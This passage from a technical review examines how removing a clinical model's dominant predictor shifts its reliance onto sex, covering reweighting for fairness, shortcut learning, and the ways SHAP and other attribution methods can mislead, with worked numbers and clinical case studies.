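Of the three choices, only reweighting keeps the effect of sex exactly as it was when the marker is removed. In a real model with many inputs, the developer would have to balance the marker between men and women who are alike on the other inputs, which requires more patients. The predictions also describe a population that doesn't exist. At the actual hospital, the average risk is still 36% for men and 22% for women, so the model's predictions are on average 6 points too low for one sex and 6 points too high for the other.

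### Making the outcome equally common in both sexes

Reweighting for fairness usually sets each person's weight by their combination of sex and outcome, as Kamiran and Calders did. Men with the outcome get a weight of 0.81 and men without it get 1.11, while women with the outcome get 1.32 and women without it get 0.91. In the weighted data, 29% of each sex has the outcome.

After reweighting, the marker's average effect is still close to 40 points, but the effect of sex changes from +2 points to −15 among patients with the marker and to −5 among those without.

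The reversal occurs because the reweighted model's average predictions for men and women must be nearly equal. The marker still raises the average for men, because more men have it, and sex is the only input that can lower it again.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, give a formula for the size of the pull. In a correctly specified logistic model that includes group membership, these weights shift the log-odds of everyone in a group by

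log-odds of the overall outcome rate − log-odds of the group's outcome rate

In the example cohort, the shift is −0.32 for men and +0.37 for women. Together, the two shifts halve a man's odds relative to those of a woman with the same marker status.

On the real, unweighted patients, the reweighted model predicts an average risk of 30.0% for men and 27.4% for women. The gap has shrunk from 14 points to under 3, so reweighting worked if debiasing means reducing the difference between groups. It failed if debiasing means reducing the model's dependence on sex, which is now over four times as large. Switching a patient's sex changes the prediction by more than 9 points on average, compared with 2 before.

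### Can the model equalise the groups without seeing sex?

Kamiran and Calders would object to a model like this one. They use the protected attribute to compute the weights but want to withhold it when the model makes predictions. They argue that using the attribute in decisions meant not to depend on it is contradictory and might make a developer legally liable.

In the example cohort, reweighting does little if the model isn't given sex. A model given only the marker predicts 51.3% for patients who have it and 10.7% for those who don't, so its average prediction is 12.2 points higher for men than for women. Retraining it with the sex–outcome weights changes these predictions to 49.6% and 12.0%, which only narrows the gap to 11.3 points. The gap narrows because the retrained model relies slightly less on the marker, which is more common in men. This also slightly lowers the prediction for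 women with the marker, although the weights were supposed to raise women's predictions.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, distinguish impact disparity, where groups get different results, from treatment disparity, where a rule handles members of different groups differently. Many fairness methods, including reweighting as Kamiran and Calders intend it, try to remove impact disparity without treatment disparity by using the protected attribute in training but not in prediction. Lipton and colleagues show that how well this works depends on how much the remaining inputs reveal about the group.

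If the other inputs completely reveal group membership, a flexible enough model can reconstruct it and do anything that a model given it directly could do. Kamiran and Calders's experiments may illustrate this. They predicted high income from American census records and got very similar results whether or not the model could use sex when predicting. The other inputs included whether a person was a husband or a wife.

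If the other inputs only partly reveal a person's group, the model favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues simulated 2,000 job applicants whom an employer had judged only on work experience. On average, men had about 11 years of experience and women about 5, and women had longer hair. They then trained a model to equalise hiring rates without seeing sex, and it did so by rewarding long hair. The model rejected several women with more than 12 years' experience because their hair was short, although they would have been hired on experience alone, and it accepted some less experienced men with long hair.

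The same thing happened on a smaller scale with records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The remaining inputs, such as country and field of interest, predicted gender only a little better than chance (AUC 0.59). Even so, the blind correction changed 43 applicants from accepted to rejected, including five women whose other characteristics looked typical of men.

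Lipton and colleagues also prove that the most accurate way to reach a chosen balance between groups is to use group membership openly, by taking the best available probabilities and applying a separate cut-off to each group. A blind rule that selects the same share of each group can at best match this accuracy. Kamiran and Calders had derived similar rules, but treated them as a theoretical ceiling because the rules use the protected attribute. On the admissions data, the blind method could raise women's admission rate to at most 77.6% of men's. Separate cut-offs raised it to 78.3% with the same accuracy, and to about 100% with a loss of less than one percentage point of accuracy.

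Separate cut-offs also let the risk model's outputs still be read as probabilities. Suppose a hospital wants to treat the same share of men and women in the example cohort. It could keep the original model, with *Z* included, and treat men whose risk is above 50% and women whose risk is above 40%. That selects the 30% of men who have both the marker and *Z*, and the 30% of women who have the marker. A man at 47% goes untreated while a woman at 45% is treated, and anyone can see this and argue about it. The reweighted model would put the average risk for women with the marker at 59%, which is false.

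These results show that a hospital must take sex into account somewhere if it decides to equalise treatment rates between groups whose true risks differ. When the developer hides sex from the model, the adjustment either relies on proxies for sex or, as with the marker, largely fails. The results don't show that the hospital should equalise the rates.

### Who bears the cost?

People often use sex–outcome weights to correct a model that misses too many cases in one group. Ionescu and colleagues studied how this affects the other group. They simulated patients whose outcomes followed a known logistic formula and were recorded accurately. The formula's three inputs were unrelated to group membership. One group had an outcome rate of 10%. The other had a rate of about 7%, 10% or 13.5%, and made up either a fifth or half of the population. For each of the six combinations, they generated 3,000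 datasets of 10,000 patients and trained models with and without weights.

Where the groups' case rates differed, the weights roughly halved the gap between their shares of positive predictions. They also raised the share of missed cases in whichever group had the higher case rate. When that group was the minority, logistic regression missed 30.7% of its cases without weights and 36.8% with them, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 group members. The gap between the two groups' shares of missed cases narrowed, but about three quarters of the narrowing came from the model missing more of the minority's cases.

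The formula for the shift in log-odds shows why reweighting disadvantages minorities most. The weights pull each group towards the overall outcome rate, which the larger group largely determines. A higher-risk minority is therefore further from that rate than a higher-risk majority would be, and its log-odds fall more. In the simulations, log-odds fell by 0.26 for a higher-risk minority and by 0.07 for a higher-risk majority, whose share of missed cases rose by only 2 points.

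Reweighting changed overall accuracy by less than a tenth of a point for all six kinds of model tested, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have noticed nothing. Before reweighting, a decision tree had almost no gap in missed cases between a higher-risk minority and the majority, but afterward it missed 4.3 points more of the minority's cases.

The same thing can happen to men in the example cohort. If the model's only inputs are sex and the marker, a hospital that treats patients with a predicted risk above 45% would treat everyone with the marker before reweighting. After sex–outcome reweighting, the predicted risk for men with the marker drops to 44% and they lose their treatment, although their true risk of 52% is the highest in the cohort.

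The simulations assume that the records are correct. If doctors miss a condition more often in one group, as may happen with postpartum depression among women from ethnic minorities, that group's recorded rate is too low and the weights may correct an error. Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge this. They used a cut-off of 50%, which is high for a condition that affects about a tenth of patients, so the number of extra missed cases could be quite different in a clinic.

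### Effects on other protected attributes

Weights that balance the data for one attribute can unbalance it for another. Davoudi, Sajdeya and colleagues (2023) found examples of this in the records of 14,263 patients who had orthopaedic surgery in Florida (*Fairness in the prediction of acute postoperative pain using machine learning models*). Their model predicted whether a patient would have moderate or severe pain the next day, with an AUC of 0.71. They compared its performance between groups defined by seven attributes and called it biased on a measure if the ratio between two groups was below 0.8 or above 1.25.

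The original model was biased by neighbourhood deprivation. It was also biased by race on one measure, with a false-alarm rate 1.36 times as high for non-White patients as for White patients. Reweighting by deprivation reduced the deprivation bias but worsened the racial bias. The disparity in false alarms remained, and the share of patients predicted to have high pain now also differed too much by race. Reweighting by race did reduce racial bias.

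The original model showed no bias between English speakers and others. After Davoudi and colleagues reweighted by language, the ratio for correctly detected high pain rose from 0.91 to 1.35, and the ratio for false alarms fell from 0.84 to 0.29. Only 229 patients did not speak English. By Kamiran and Calders's formula, their weights would have been 1.16 for those with high pain and 0.82 for the rest. Such mild weights seem unlikely to change the model so much, so chance in a very small group may explain a good part of the change. The model showed no bias by sex before or after reweighting.

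A much larger comparison suggests that reweighting for one protected attribute does less harm to fairness for another than many other methods do. Chen, Sarro and colleagues (2023) tested eleven fairness methods on five datasets, two of them about healthcare use, in *Fairness Improvement with Multiple Protected Attributes*. Each dataset has two protected attributes, such as sex and race. They applied each method to one attribute and measured the change in fairness for the other, using four kinds of model and three measures of fairness, which makes 120 scenarios per method.

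Averaged across methods, fairness for the neglected attribute got worse in 57.5% of scenarios, and the deterioration was large and statistically significant in 29.1%. With the worst method, it got worse in 88.3%. With reweighting, it got worse in 49.2%, so it was about as likely to improve as to worsen, and the deterioration was large and statistically significant in only 2.5%. The outcomes in Davoudi and colleagues' examples can occur, but this comparison gives little reason to expect them as a rule.

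Chen and colleagues also found that harm to the neglected attribute was less common in datasets where the two attributes were positively correlated, meaning that people privileged on one tended to be privileged on the other. In such datasets, helping one disadvantaged group tends to help the other. In the credit dataset, where sex and age had a slight negative correlation, the eleven methods harmed the neglected attribute in about 80% of scenarios.

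A developer who cares about both sex and race can include both in the weights from the start. When Chen and colleagues did this, reweighting reduced the largest gap between any two subgroups, such as White men and non-White women, in 90% of scenarios, and lowered accuracy by only about 0.2%. However, each additional attribute splits the patients into smaller groups, which can produce extreme weights.

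### When a model has several shortcuts

When a developer suppresses one input, inputs other than protected attributes can also gain influence. The clearest experiments come from image recognition, where researchers can add shortcuts to pictures and control them exactly.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built a set of pictures in which a network must tell city cars, such as hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture contains two shortcuts, an urban or rural background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In the training pictures, each shortcut matches the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network got 97.6% of such pictures right. Its accuracy fell by 15 percentage points when only the background was misleading, by 11 when only the object was, and by 69 when both were.

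They then tried four methods that use labels for the shortcuts, mostly to reweight or resample the training pictures. All four reduced both weaknesses when given labels for both shortcuts. With labels for the background alone, the methods reduced the loss from misleading backgrounds, but the loss from misleading objects grew from 11 points to between 14 and 36. With labels for the object alone, the loss from misleading backgrounds grew from 15 points to between 19 and 60. The 60-point loss came from the method that discards pictures until the labelled groups are equal in size.

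This looks like a shift of reliance from one shortcut to another, and Li and colleagues interpret it that way. But they measured accuracy, which, as the previous section explained, can also fall because a suppressed input no longer offsets another input whose influence hasn't changed. Alavi tested that explanation on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water scenes, some with a watermark as a second shortcut. Neutralising the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Neutralising the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading. Both drops are in the direction this explanation predicts. But accuracy on the worst group of pictures rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with the background neutralised, and to 98.2% with both neutralised.

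Alavi's results are more encouraging than Li and colleagues' name for the problem suggests, but losses can still be severe if many shortcuts remain. In another experiment, Alavi put eight shortcuts into pictures of cats and dogs and neutralised four. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only the other four were misleading.

That experiment also showed that counting changed answers can miss a network's reliance on a shortcut. When eight shortcuts pointed to the same answer, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven outweighed it. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, whereas measuring how far the network's score moved revealed all eight. Similarly, a developer who switches patients' recorded sex and counts how many treatment decisions change could miss reliance on sex that the average change in predicted probability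 would show.

It is also not enough to confirm that the suspect input has lost its influence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* criticises the usual evaluations for stopping there, since they don't establish whether the model now uses anything more meaningful. In the example cohort, marker–outcome weights and deletion would both pass such a check, yet the effect of sex would be about 3 points in one model and 14 in the other.

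## How do feature-attribution methods show the shift, and when do they mislead?

Studies of clinical risk models often rank the inputs by importance, usually with SHAP. A developer can compare the rankings before and after removing the dominant predictor to check whether the model now relies more on sex. In the example cohort, sex moves from last to first, and the model does rely on it more. But sex can also rise in the ranking when its effect hasn't changed, and a real shift can look small or disappear depending on the version of SHAP, the coding of the inputs, and random variation in a single training run.

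### How SHAP divides a prediction

SHAP takes the difference between one patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the inputs. The rule comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. With *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

φ*ᵢ* = sum over all sets *T* of other inputs of [ |*T*|! (*n* − |*T*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*T* and *i*) − *v*(*T*) ]

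Here *v*(*T*) is the model's expected prediction when only the inputs in *T* are known, and |*T*| is the number of inputs in *T*. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *T* come before input *i*. The second is the change in the expected prediction when *i* becomes known too. The contribution of input *i* is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when *i* is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the patient's inputs one at a time.

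For a linear model there is a shortcut. If the unknown inputs vary independently of the known ones, the order makes no difference, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, give the contribution as

coefficient × (patient's value − average value)

A woman in the example cohort who has both the marker and *Z* has a predicted risk of 0.55, which is 0.26 above the average of 0.29. Of that difference, the marker contributes 0.40 × (1 − 0.45) = 0.22, *Z* contributes 0.05, and her sex contributes 0.02 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.01.

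Developers rank the inputs by averaging the absolute value of each input's contributions over all patients. Sex contributes 0.01 for every man and −0.01 for every woman, so its importance is 0.010. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* that this calculation does not use the true outcomes. SHAP therefore measures how much a model uses sex, whether or not that improves the predictions.

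### Absolute and relative importance

| Input | Importance before removal | Share | Importance after removal | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | 0.198 | 77% | – | – |
| *Z* | 0.050 | 19% | 0.050 | 42% |
| Sex | 0.010 | 4% | 0.070 | 58% |

*Z*'s share more than doubles, although *Z* adds 10 percentage points to a patient's risk in both models. The rise is an artefact of making the shares sum to 100%, which spreads the marker's 77% across the other inputs when the marker is removed.

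The absolute importance of sex rises sevenfold, in line with its coefficient, which reflects a real shift in reliance. Its share of total importance rises fifteenfold, which exaggerates the shift. That share would rise from 4% to 17% even if the marker were equally common in both sexes, so that removing it shifted no reliance.

Absolute values should also be on the probability scale. Software often computes SHAP values for logistic models and boosted trees in log-odds, and log-odds values can hide a shift just as logistic coefficients can.

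### Two versions of SHAP

Calculating an expected prediction from only some of the inputs requires an assumption about the rest. Interventional SHAP draws the unknown inputs from the whole population. Conditional SHAP, which Chen, Janizek and colleagues call observational, draws them from patients who match on the known inputs. If we know only that a patient is male, interventional SHAP gives him a 45% chance of having the marker and conditional SHAP gives him 60%.

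The table above uses interventional SHAP. Under conditional SHAP, learning that a patient is male before learning his marker status raises the expected risk from 29% to 36%, because men are more likely to have the marker. Learning it afterwards adds only about 1 point. The average is about 4 points, so the importance of sex in the original model is 0.040, compared with 0.010 under interventional SHAP. After the marker is removed, both versions give 0.070 because the two remaining inputs are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the versions agree only under this condition. Removing the marker therefore increases the importance of sex sevenfold under interventional SHAP but less than twofold under conditional SHAP.

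Conditional SHAP can credit a variable that the model doesn't use. If the example model had no term for sex, sex would still score 0.030 through its association with the marker. Chen, Janizek and colleagues found the same effect in American survey data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model on age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Conditional SHAP credited body-mass index, which wasn't an input, because it is correlated with the inputs. Interventional SHAP gave it no credit.

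They argue that the choice depends on the purpose. The interventional version is "true to the model" and the conditional version "true to the data". In an experiment with a model of loan defaults, they reset each applicant's top-ranked inputs to average values. Predicted default risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking, because some of the top inputs in the conditional ranking hardly affected the model.

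The interventional version is better for checking whether reliance has shifted, because that is a question about the model itself. The conditional version is useful for finding proxies. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of redlining, where a lender's model has no access to race but uses neighbourhood in its place. An interventional analysis would correctly give race an attribution of zero, but readers could wrongly conclude from this that the model does not discriminate by race.

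### What the other measures show

Researchers also use several measures based on prediction error. The table shows their values for sex in the example cohort, with error measured by the Brier score.

| Measure | What it captures | Before removal | After removal | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional SHAP | How far sex moves this model's predictions | 0.010 | 0.070 | 7 times |
| Conditional SHAP | How much sex reveals about the predictions, directly or through other inputs | 0.040 | 0.070 | 1.8 times |
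| Permutation importance | How much worse this model predicts after someone shuffles sex among the patients | 0.0002 | 0.0098 | 49 times |
| Gain in a single decision tree | How much the tree's splits on sex reduced error in training | 0.00009 | 0.0049 | 54 times |
| Loss from dropping sex and refitting | How much accuracy a developer gives up by doing without sex | 0.00009 | 0.0049 | 54 times |

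All five increases measure the same change in the same model. The last three are so large partly because squared error grows with the square of an effect. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) shows that, for a linear model, an input's expected permutation importance is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, so a coefficient seven times as large gives an importance 49 times as large.

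A more serious weakness of permutation importance is that shuffling one column creates patients who could not exist. In Hooker and Mentch's example, a model has both sex and pregnancy as inputs, and shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model's predictions for them are extrapolations. In their simulations, two inputs had a correlation of 0.9 with each other and the same true effect as three unrelated inputs. Permutation importance ranked all five equally in linear models, but ranked the correlated pair highest in random forests and neural networks. In a flexible model that includes both sex and a marker correlated with it, permutation importance could therefore overstate the importance of sex before the marker is removed, which would hide part of the rise afterwards. Interventional SHAP has the same weakness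 because it also mixes values from different patients.

Dropping sex and refitting avoids creating impossible patients but doesn't measure how much a given model uses sex. The result also depends on which other inputs can replace sex, a drawback that *Feature Importance* (2023) discusses. If a model contains two identical laboratory tests, dropping either one doesn't worsen performance, so both score zero even if the predictions depend on them heavily. Ewald and colleagues prove that no single score can show both whether an input is associated with the outcome and whether it adds anything once the other inputs are known. Different measures normally disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

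### Importance after repeated removals

Software for tree-based models usually reports gain, most often as a share of the total gain across features. In the example cohort, *Z*'s gain is 0.0025 both before and after the removal, but its share rises from 6% to 34%.

*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (Einarsson, Oestmo and colleagues, 2024) tracked the importance of inputs through repeated removals. The model predicts where crime will occur, so that police can plan patrols, from about 150 inputs such as weather, earlier crimes and census data. The researchers deleted inputs that had both a high gain and a high correlation with the racial make-up of an area, retrained the model, and checked the remaining inputs against the same threshold, for up to five rounds. Accuracy held up in all four cities.

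The relative gain of the remaining inputs often rose sharply after related inputs were removed, enough to push some of them over the threshold in turn. A shift of reliance would produce this pattern. But Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that removing some inputs changes the relative importance of all the others. Absolute values would be needed to tell how much of the rise came simply from dividing the total among fewer inputs.

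In the footnote, Einarsson and colleagues also play down the worry that the deletions might never end, noting that only about 4% of their 2,804 training runs completed five rounds. That denominator counts every retraining separately, including 1,744 runs from before the rounds began. Of the 322 models that entered the first round, 114 (35%) reached the fifth.

### The coding of an input changes its rank

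Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, tested how SHAP explanations change when a developer groups ages into ranges or merges racial categories. They used census records of 46,144 people in Virginia to predict whether income exceeded $50,000, and 25,524 records to predict public health insurance.

Retraining the income model with age grouped into 5 or 10 ranges moved age by as much as 20 places in the importance ranking for some people. Where age had been the most important input, it often fell by three to five places. Some of this is a real change in the model, because age ranges carry less information than exact ages.

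The more worrying experiments changed only the data given to SHAP, not the model. Merging Black and White people into one category brought the SHAP importance of race close to zero for the insurance model, although the model still used the original categories. The altered explanations still added up to the model's actual decision for at least 98% of people, so checking those sums would rarely have exposed the change.

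This problem can affect even sex, because software often codes it as two columns, one for "male" and one for "female". Once the marker is removed in the example cohort, a model might split the effect of sex evenly between the columns, adding 7 points for "male" and subtracting 7 for "female". Each column would then have an importance of 0.035 and rank below *Z* at 0.050. Adding the two contributions for each patient before averaging restores the correct figure of 0.070.

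### Correlated inputs share the credit

The same dilution affects any set of inputs that carry overlapping information. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021) considers the extreme case of a regression with *d* perfect copies of one input. Each copy gets a Shapley value of 1/*d* of the total, so with enough copies, vital information looks negligible. A model that replaced a removed marker with ten weak proxies for sex might therefore show no prominent sex-related input.

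Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups*, propose measuring the importance of inputs as a group. Their method applies to additive models, which predict by summing a separate curve for each input. It adds up the contributions of all the inputs in the group for each patient, then averages the absolute values of these sums across patients. Opposing contributions within a patient therefore cancel out, while those in the same direction accumulate. Developers can choose the groups after training the model, without retraining it.

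They applied it to 105,336 hip-replacement patients in Pennsylvania, 0.3% of whom died within 90 days. Neighbourhood measures, including household income, education and internet access, each looked weak individually, but as a group they were about eight times as important as race, and more important than age and sex combined. Neighbourhood is correlated with race in much of America, so the group's importance may include some of what the model would otherwise attribute to race. The result therefore doesn't show that race hardly matters in this model.

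To detect a shift of reliance onto sex, the obvious features to group are sex and its likely proxies, such as height or haemoglobin. Choosing the proxies takes judgement, so a developer should do it before seeing the results.

### Rankings change from one training run to the next

Retraining the same kind of model on slightly different data, or with a different random seed, can change how its inputs rank in importance, though the top input often stays the same. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) trained 100 models of credit-card default, and the same input ranked first in 96 of them and second in the other four. The lowest-ranked inputs were also stable, but those in the middle changed rank considerably. Sex will often rank in the middle.

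Models' full feature rankings can correlate highly even when the models disagree about which inputs matter most. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026), different kinds of model ranked 47 inputs, and the correlations between their rankings were 0.83 to 0.98, mainly because all the models agreed on which inputs hardly mattered. Their top fives had an average overlap of only 0.44, measured as the number of shared inputs divided by the number appearing in either list.

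Even the top of a feature ranking can be unstable in clinical data. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) examined the individual models in an ensemble trained on the Framingham heart data. Diastolic and systolic blood pressure, which are closely correlated, were the top two features in one model but ranked at the bottom in some of the others.

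Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. Suppose two inputs are correlated and equally useful. One training run produces a model that relies more on the first, and another produces a model that relies more on the second but predicts equally well. A ranking that describes each model faithfully must then change between runs. The only stable alternative is to report a tie, which leaves the ranking incomplete. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

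They conclude that if a proxy for a protected attribute is correlated with a legitimate input of similar importance, a fairness audit of one trained model will rank the proxy higher than that input about half the time. Switching to conditional SHAP doesn't help when the two effects are equal.

The simulations don't settle how similar two effects must be for reversals to occur, so it is unclear how often the problem arises. With a correlation of 0.9, one set of simulations stopped producing reversals only when the effects differed by 1.0, while another stopped at 0.2. In the example cohort, the marker is unlikely to be confused with sex, since one effect is twenty times the other and the correlation is only 0.3. Confusion is more likely after the marker is removed, when the model may include several correlated inputs with effects about as large as that of sex.

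Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the importances from at least 25 retrained models. This steadies the ranking but leaves a bias, because importances are absolute values, so positive and negative errors don't cancel. If a developer trains the example model on 381 patients, the number Xia and Yang had, the estimated coefficient for sex will vary widely around 0.02 and will sometimes be negative. Standard large-sample formulas put the average importance of sex at about 0.019, nearly double the true 0.010, so the sevenfold rise after removing the marker would look less than fourfold.

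Averaging the retrained models' predictions and then explaining the averaged model lets positive and negative errors cancel. *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026) recommends this order for measures based on prediction error, whose inaccuracy comes mainly from the models' own errors.

Retraining many times can be slow. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) offers a faster way to find fragile SHAP values. A decision tree sorts patients into groups called leaves and predicts each leaf's observed rate. If 20 of the 60 patients in a leaf have the disease, adding one imaginary patient whose outcome is unknown gives a rate between 20/61 and 21/61. Zhu and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest SHAP value that each input could have, however a few such patients are distributed over the leaves.

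With two imaginary patients added to a diabetes model, the contribution of one woman's glucose ranged from 0.133 to 0.141 and that of her body-mass index from 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two is uncertain, but both are clearly above age, whose interval ends at 0.073. Inputs with wide intervals also tended to vary more under actual retraining, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.92 for random forests and 0.36 to 0.57 for single trees. Because the method keeps the structure of the trees fixed, it can flag an unstable SHAP value in either the original or the refitted model, but not the uncertainty that comes from growing different trees.

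### Models built to hide their reliance

Hwang and colleagues also review cases where people deliberately made explanations misleading. Slack and colleagues built a classifier that discriminates on real records but behaves fairly on the artificial ones that SHAP generates. Baniecki and Biecek altered the data used for the explanation until SHAP produced the values they wanted. Laberge and colleagues left the model and the individual records unchanged but chose a biased sample for the background population, against which SHAP compares each patient.

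In the example cohort, sex contributes 7 points to each man's prediction after the marker is removed. With a biased background sample of 90% men, it would contribute only 0.14 × (1 − 0.9), or 1.4 points. The contribution for women would grow from 7 points to 12.6, so an auditor who examined only men would miss the shift that one who examined both sexes would notice.

Hwang and colleagues tested a similar trick with age, using a search program to find the age ranges that made age look least important. An auditor who receives prepared data from the developer can't easily detect this, and the researchers recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

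### A minimum test for a shift

A more direct test is the one that also suits logistic models: switching each patient's recorded sex. Hooker and Mentch describe the general technique, known as an individual conditional expectation plot, which traces one patient's prediction as a single input varies. To test for a shift, a developer can:

1. Draw a random sample of the training patients, with replacement and of the same size as the original, and train the model on it both with and without the dominant predictor.
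2. Take a fixed set of test patients and predict each one's risk twice with each model, once recorded as a man and once as a woman, leaving everything else unchanged.
3. Average the male-minus-female difference for each model, in percentage points, and subtract the original model's average from the refitted model's.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

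Using the same sample for both models makes the test much more sensitive. With 381 patients from the example cohort, the 95% interval for the effect of sex would run from about −6.5 to 10.5 points in the original model and from about 5 to 23 points in the refitted one. These intervals overlap, but the two estimates rise and fall together from sample to sample, so the interval for their difference is narrower, at about 7 to 17 points, and excludes zero.

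A developer should also average the absolute differences, because effects in opposite directions cancel out in the signed average. This average has the same upward bias as SHAP importance. The developer can estimate the bias by shuffling sex among the training patients and retraining, since any effect of sex that remains is noise.

Some switched records will be impossible, such as a man with a complication of pregnancy, and the developer should leave these patients out. If the study also reports SHAP values, they should be absolute, and the study should state which version of SHAP, background population and coding it used. Sarpong and Commey provide a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

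Testing a model by changing the recorded sex only works if sex is an input. Otherwise, the predictions can't change, and the developer has to look for proxies with conditional SHAP or group importance.

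## What happened in clinical studies that dropped their strongest predictor?

In several recent clinical studies, researchers deleted a leading predictor and retrained the model, but none of the studies isolates the effect on the model's reliance on sex. Where a new ranking of inputs is available, the top input was usually a measurement closely related to the deleted one. One study reports the coefficient for a protected attribute, age, before and after the deletion, and it grew by half.

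The researchers mostly wanted to show that their models' performance didn't depend on one suspect input, such as a score that also helps define the outcome. They weren't trying to debias the models, so many reported the AUC without that input and little else.

Deleting the top input doesn't by itself change the order of the remaining ones, so a change in that order can still be informative. If an input jumps from eighth to first, the refitted model probably relies on it more than before. A swap between neighbours is weak evidence, given how much rankings vary between training runs.

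### The closest measurement usually takes over

In *Predicting and explaining poor prognosis in diabetic kidney disease*, Qian, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 168 patients, 79 of whom died, started dialysis or received a transplant. In three of the four models they examined, the strongest of the nine predictors was eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood. After they removed eGFR and retrained the models, serum creatinine ranked first in all three. In the logistic model, creatinine overtook albumin and an immune protein.

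This is hardly surprising, because laboratories usually calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex, and creatinine, the main ingredient, was still in the model. Dropping eGFR removed a large adjustment for age and sex. Under the widely used 2021 CKD-EPI formula, at the creatinine levels typical of these patients, a woman's eGFR is about 25% lower than that of a man with the same age and creatinine. A model with creatinine but no eGFR would need sex as an input to recover this information, so the theory predicts a shift onto sex, but sex wasn't one of the nine predictors.

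A study of knee pain in older adults, *Smartphone-Based Physical Performance and Multidimensional Determinants of Self-Reported Knee Pain*, had a similar result. The strongest predictor was the answer to the pain question in EQ-5D, a five-question survey of general health. When the researchers deleted that answer, the strongest predictor became the EQ-5D utility score, which combines all five answers, including the one about pain. The next three inputs (a housing variable, walking and body-mass index) kept their order, and the AUC changed by only 0.001.

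*Interpretable machine learning for postoperative sepsis prediction in ICU patients* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the clearest reordering of predictors. The study included 1,729 intensive-care patients who had undergone surgery to remove a collection of blood inside the skull, 717 of whom developed sepsis. The researchers' preferred model used XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. SOFA was the strongest of its 13 predictors. After they removed SOFA and retrained the model, the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades consciousness, rose from eighth place to first.

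The coma scale is also part of SOFA, where it provides the nervous system score. Drugs that raise blood pressure count towards SOFA as well, but they didn't rise in the ranking and slipped behind pneumonia. This fits the correlations, as SOFA was more strongly correlated with the coma scale (−0.53) than with the drugs (0.30). On held-out patients from the training hospital, the AUC fell from 0.794 to 0.757. It fell by 0.009 to 0.024 in three other patient groups, and each of those drops could be due to chance.

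In the next study, it was less obvious which predictor would replace the strongest one. In *Machine learning–based prediction of in-hospital deep vein thrombosis in patients with stroke*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used records of 21,459 people, 6% of whom developed a deep vein clot. Their strongest predictor was D-dimer, a protein fragment that appears in the blood when the body breaks down a clot. They couldn't tell whether laboratories had measured it before or after the diagnosis, so they also trained models without it.

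In an XGBoost model with eight predictors, lactate rose from third to first when D-dimer was removed, passing C-reactive protein, which had ranked second. In a larger model with 18 remaining predictors, the new leader was α-hydroxybutyrate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that leaks from damaged tissue. Unlike D-dimer, neither lactate nor this enzyme is a marker of clotting. The "nearest substitute" for a removed predictor therefore depends on which others the developer has kept.

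### How much could the other inputs replace?

The variance inflation factor gives a rough estimate of how much of an input's variation the other inputs can predict. It equals 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is that share. Zhu, Lin and colleagues report a factor of 4.3 for D-dimer, so the other candidates could predict roughly 77% of its variation. In Yu and colleagues' data, no factor was above about 1.5, so the other inputs could predict at most about 35% of the variation in SOFA.

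Deleting SOFA therefore left a larger share of the predictor's information missing. In a case like this, the theory would predict a shift onto sex if SOFA scores differed between otherwise similar men and women, but neither model had sex as an input.

The reason is that in the kidney, sepsis and stroke studies, the researchers selected the inputs while the dominant predictor was still available. Sex was among the original candidates, but the selection procedure excluded it. The researchers later removed the dominant predictor from the short list and retrained on the remaining inputs, without reconsidering the excluded candidates.

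In the example cohort, sex has so small an effect while the marker is present that a selection procedure could easily discard it. If the developer then deletes the marker without repeating the selection, the model can't use sex to replace the lost information, and its predictions are too low for men and too high for women. Sex may therefore be absent from these new rankings because it was discarded before the strongest predictor was removed, so its absence isn't evidence that removal is harmless.

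### Two studies that repeated the selection

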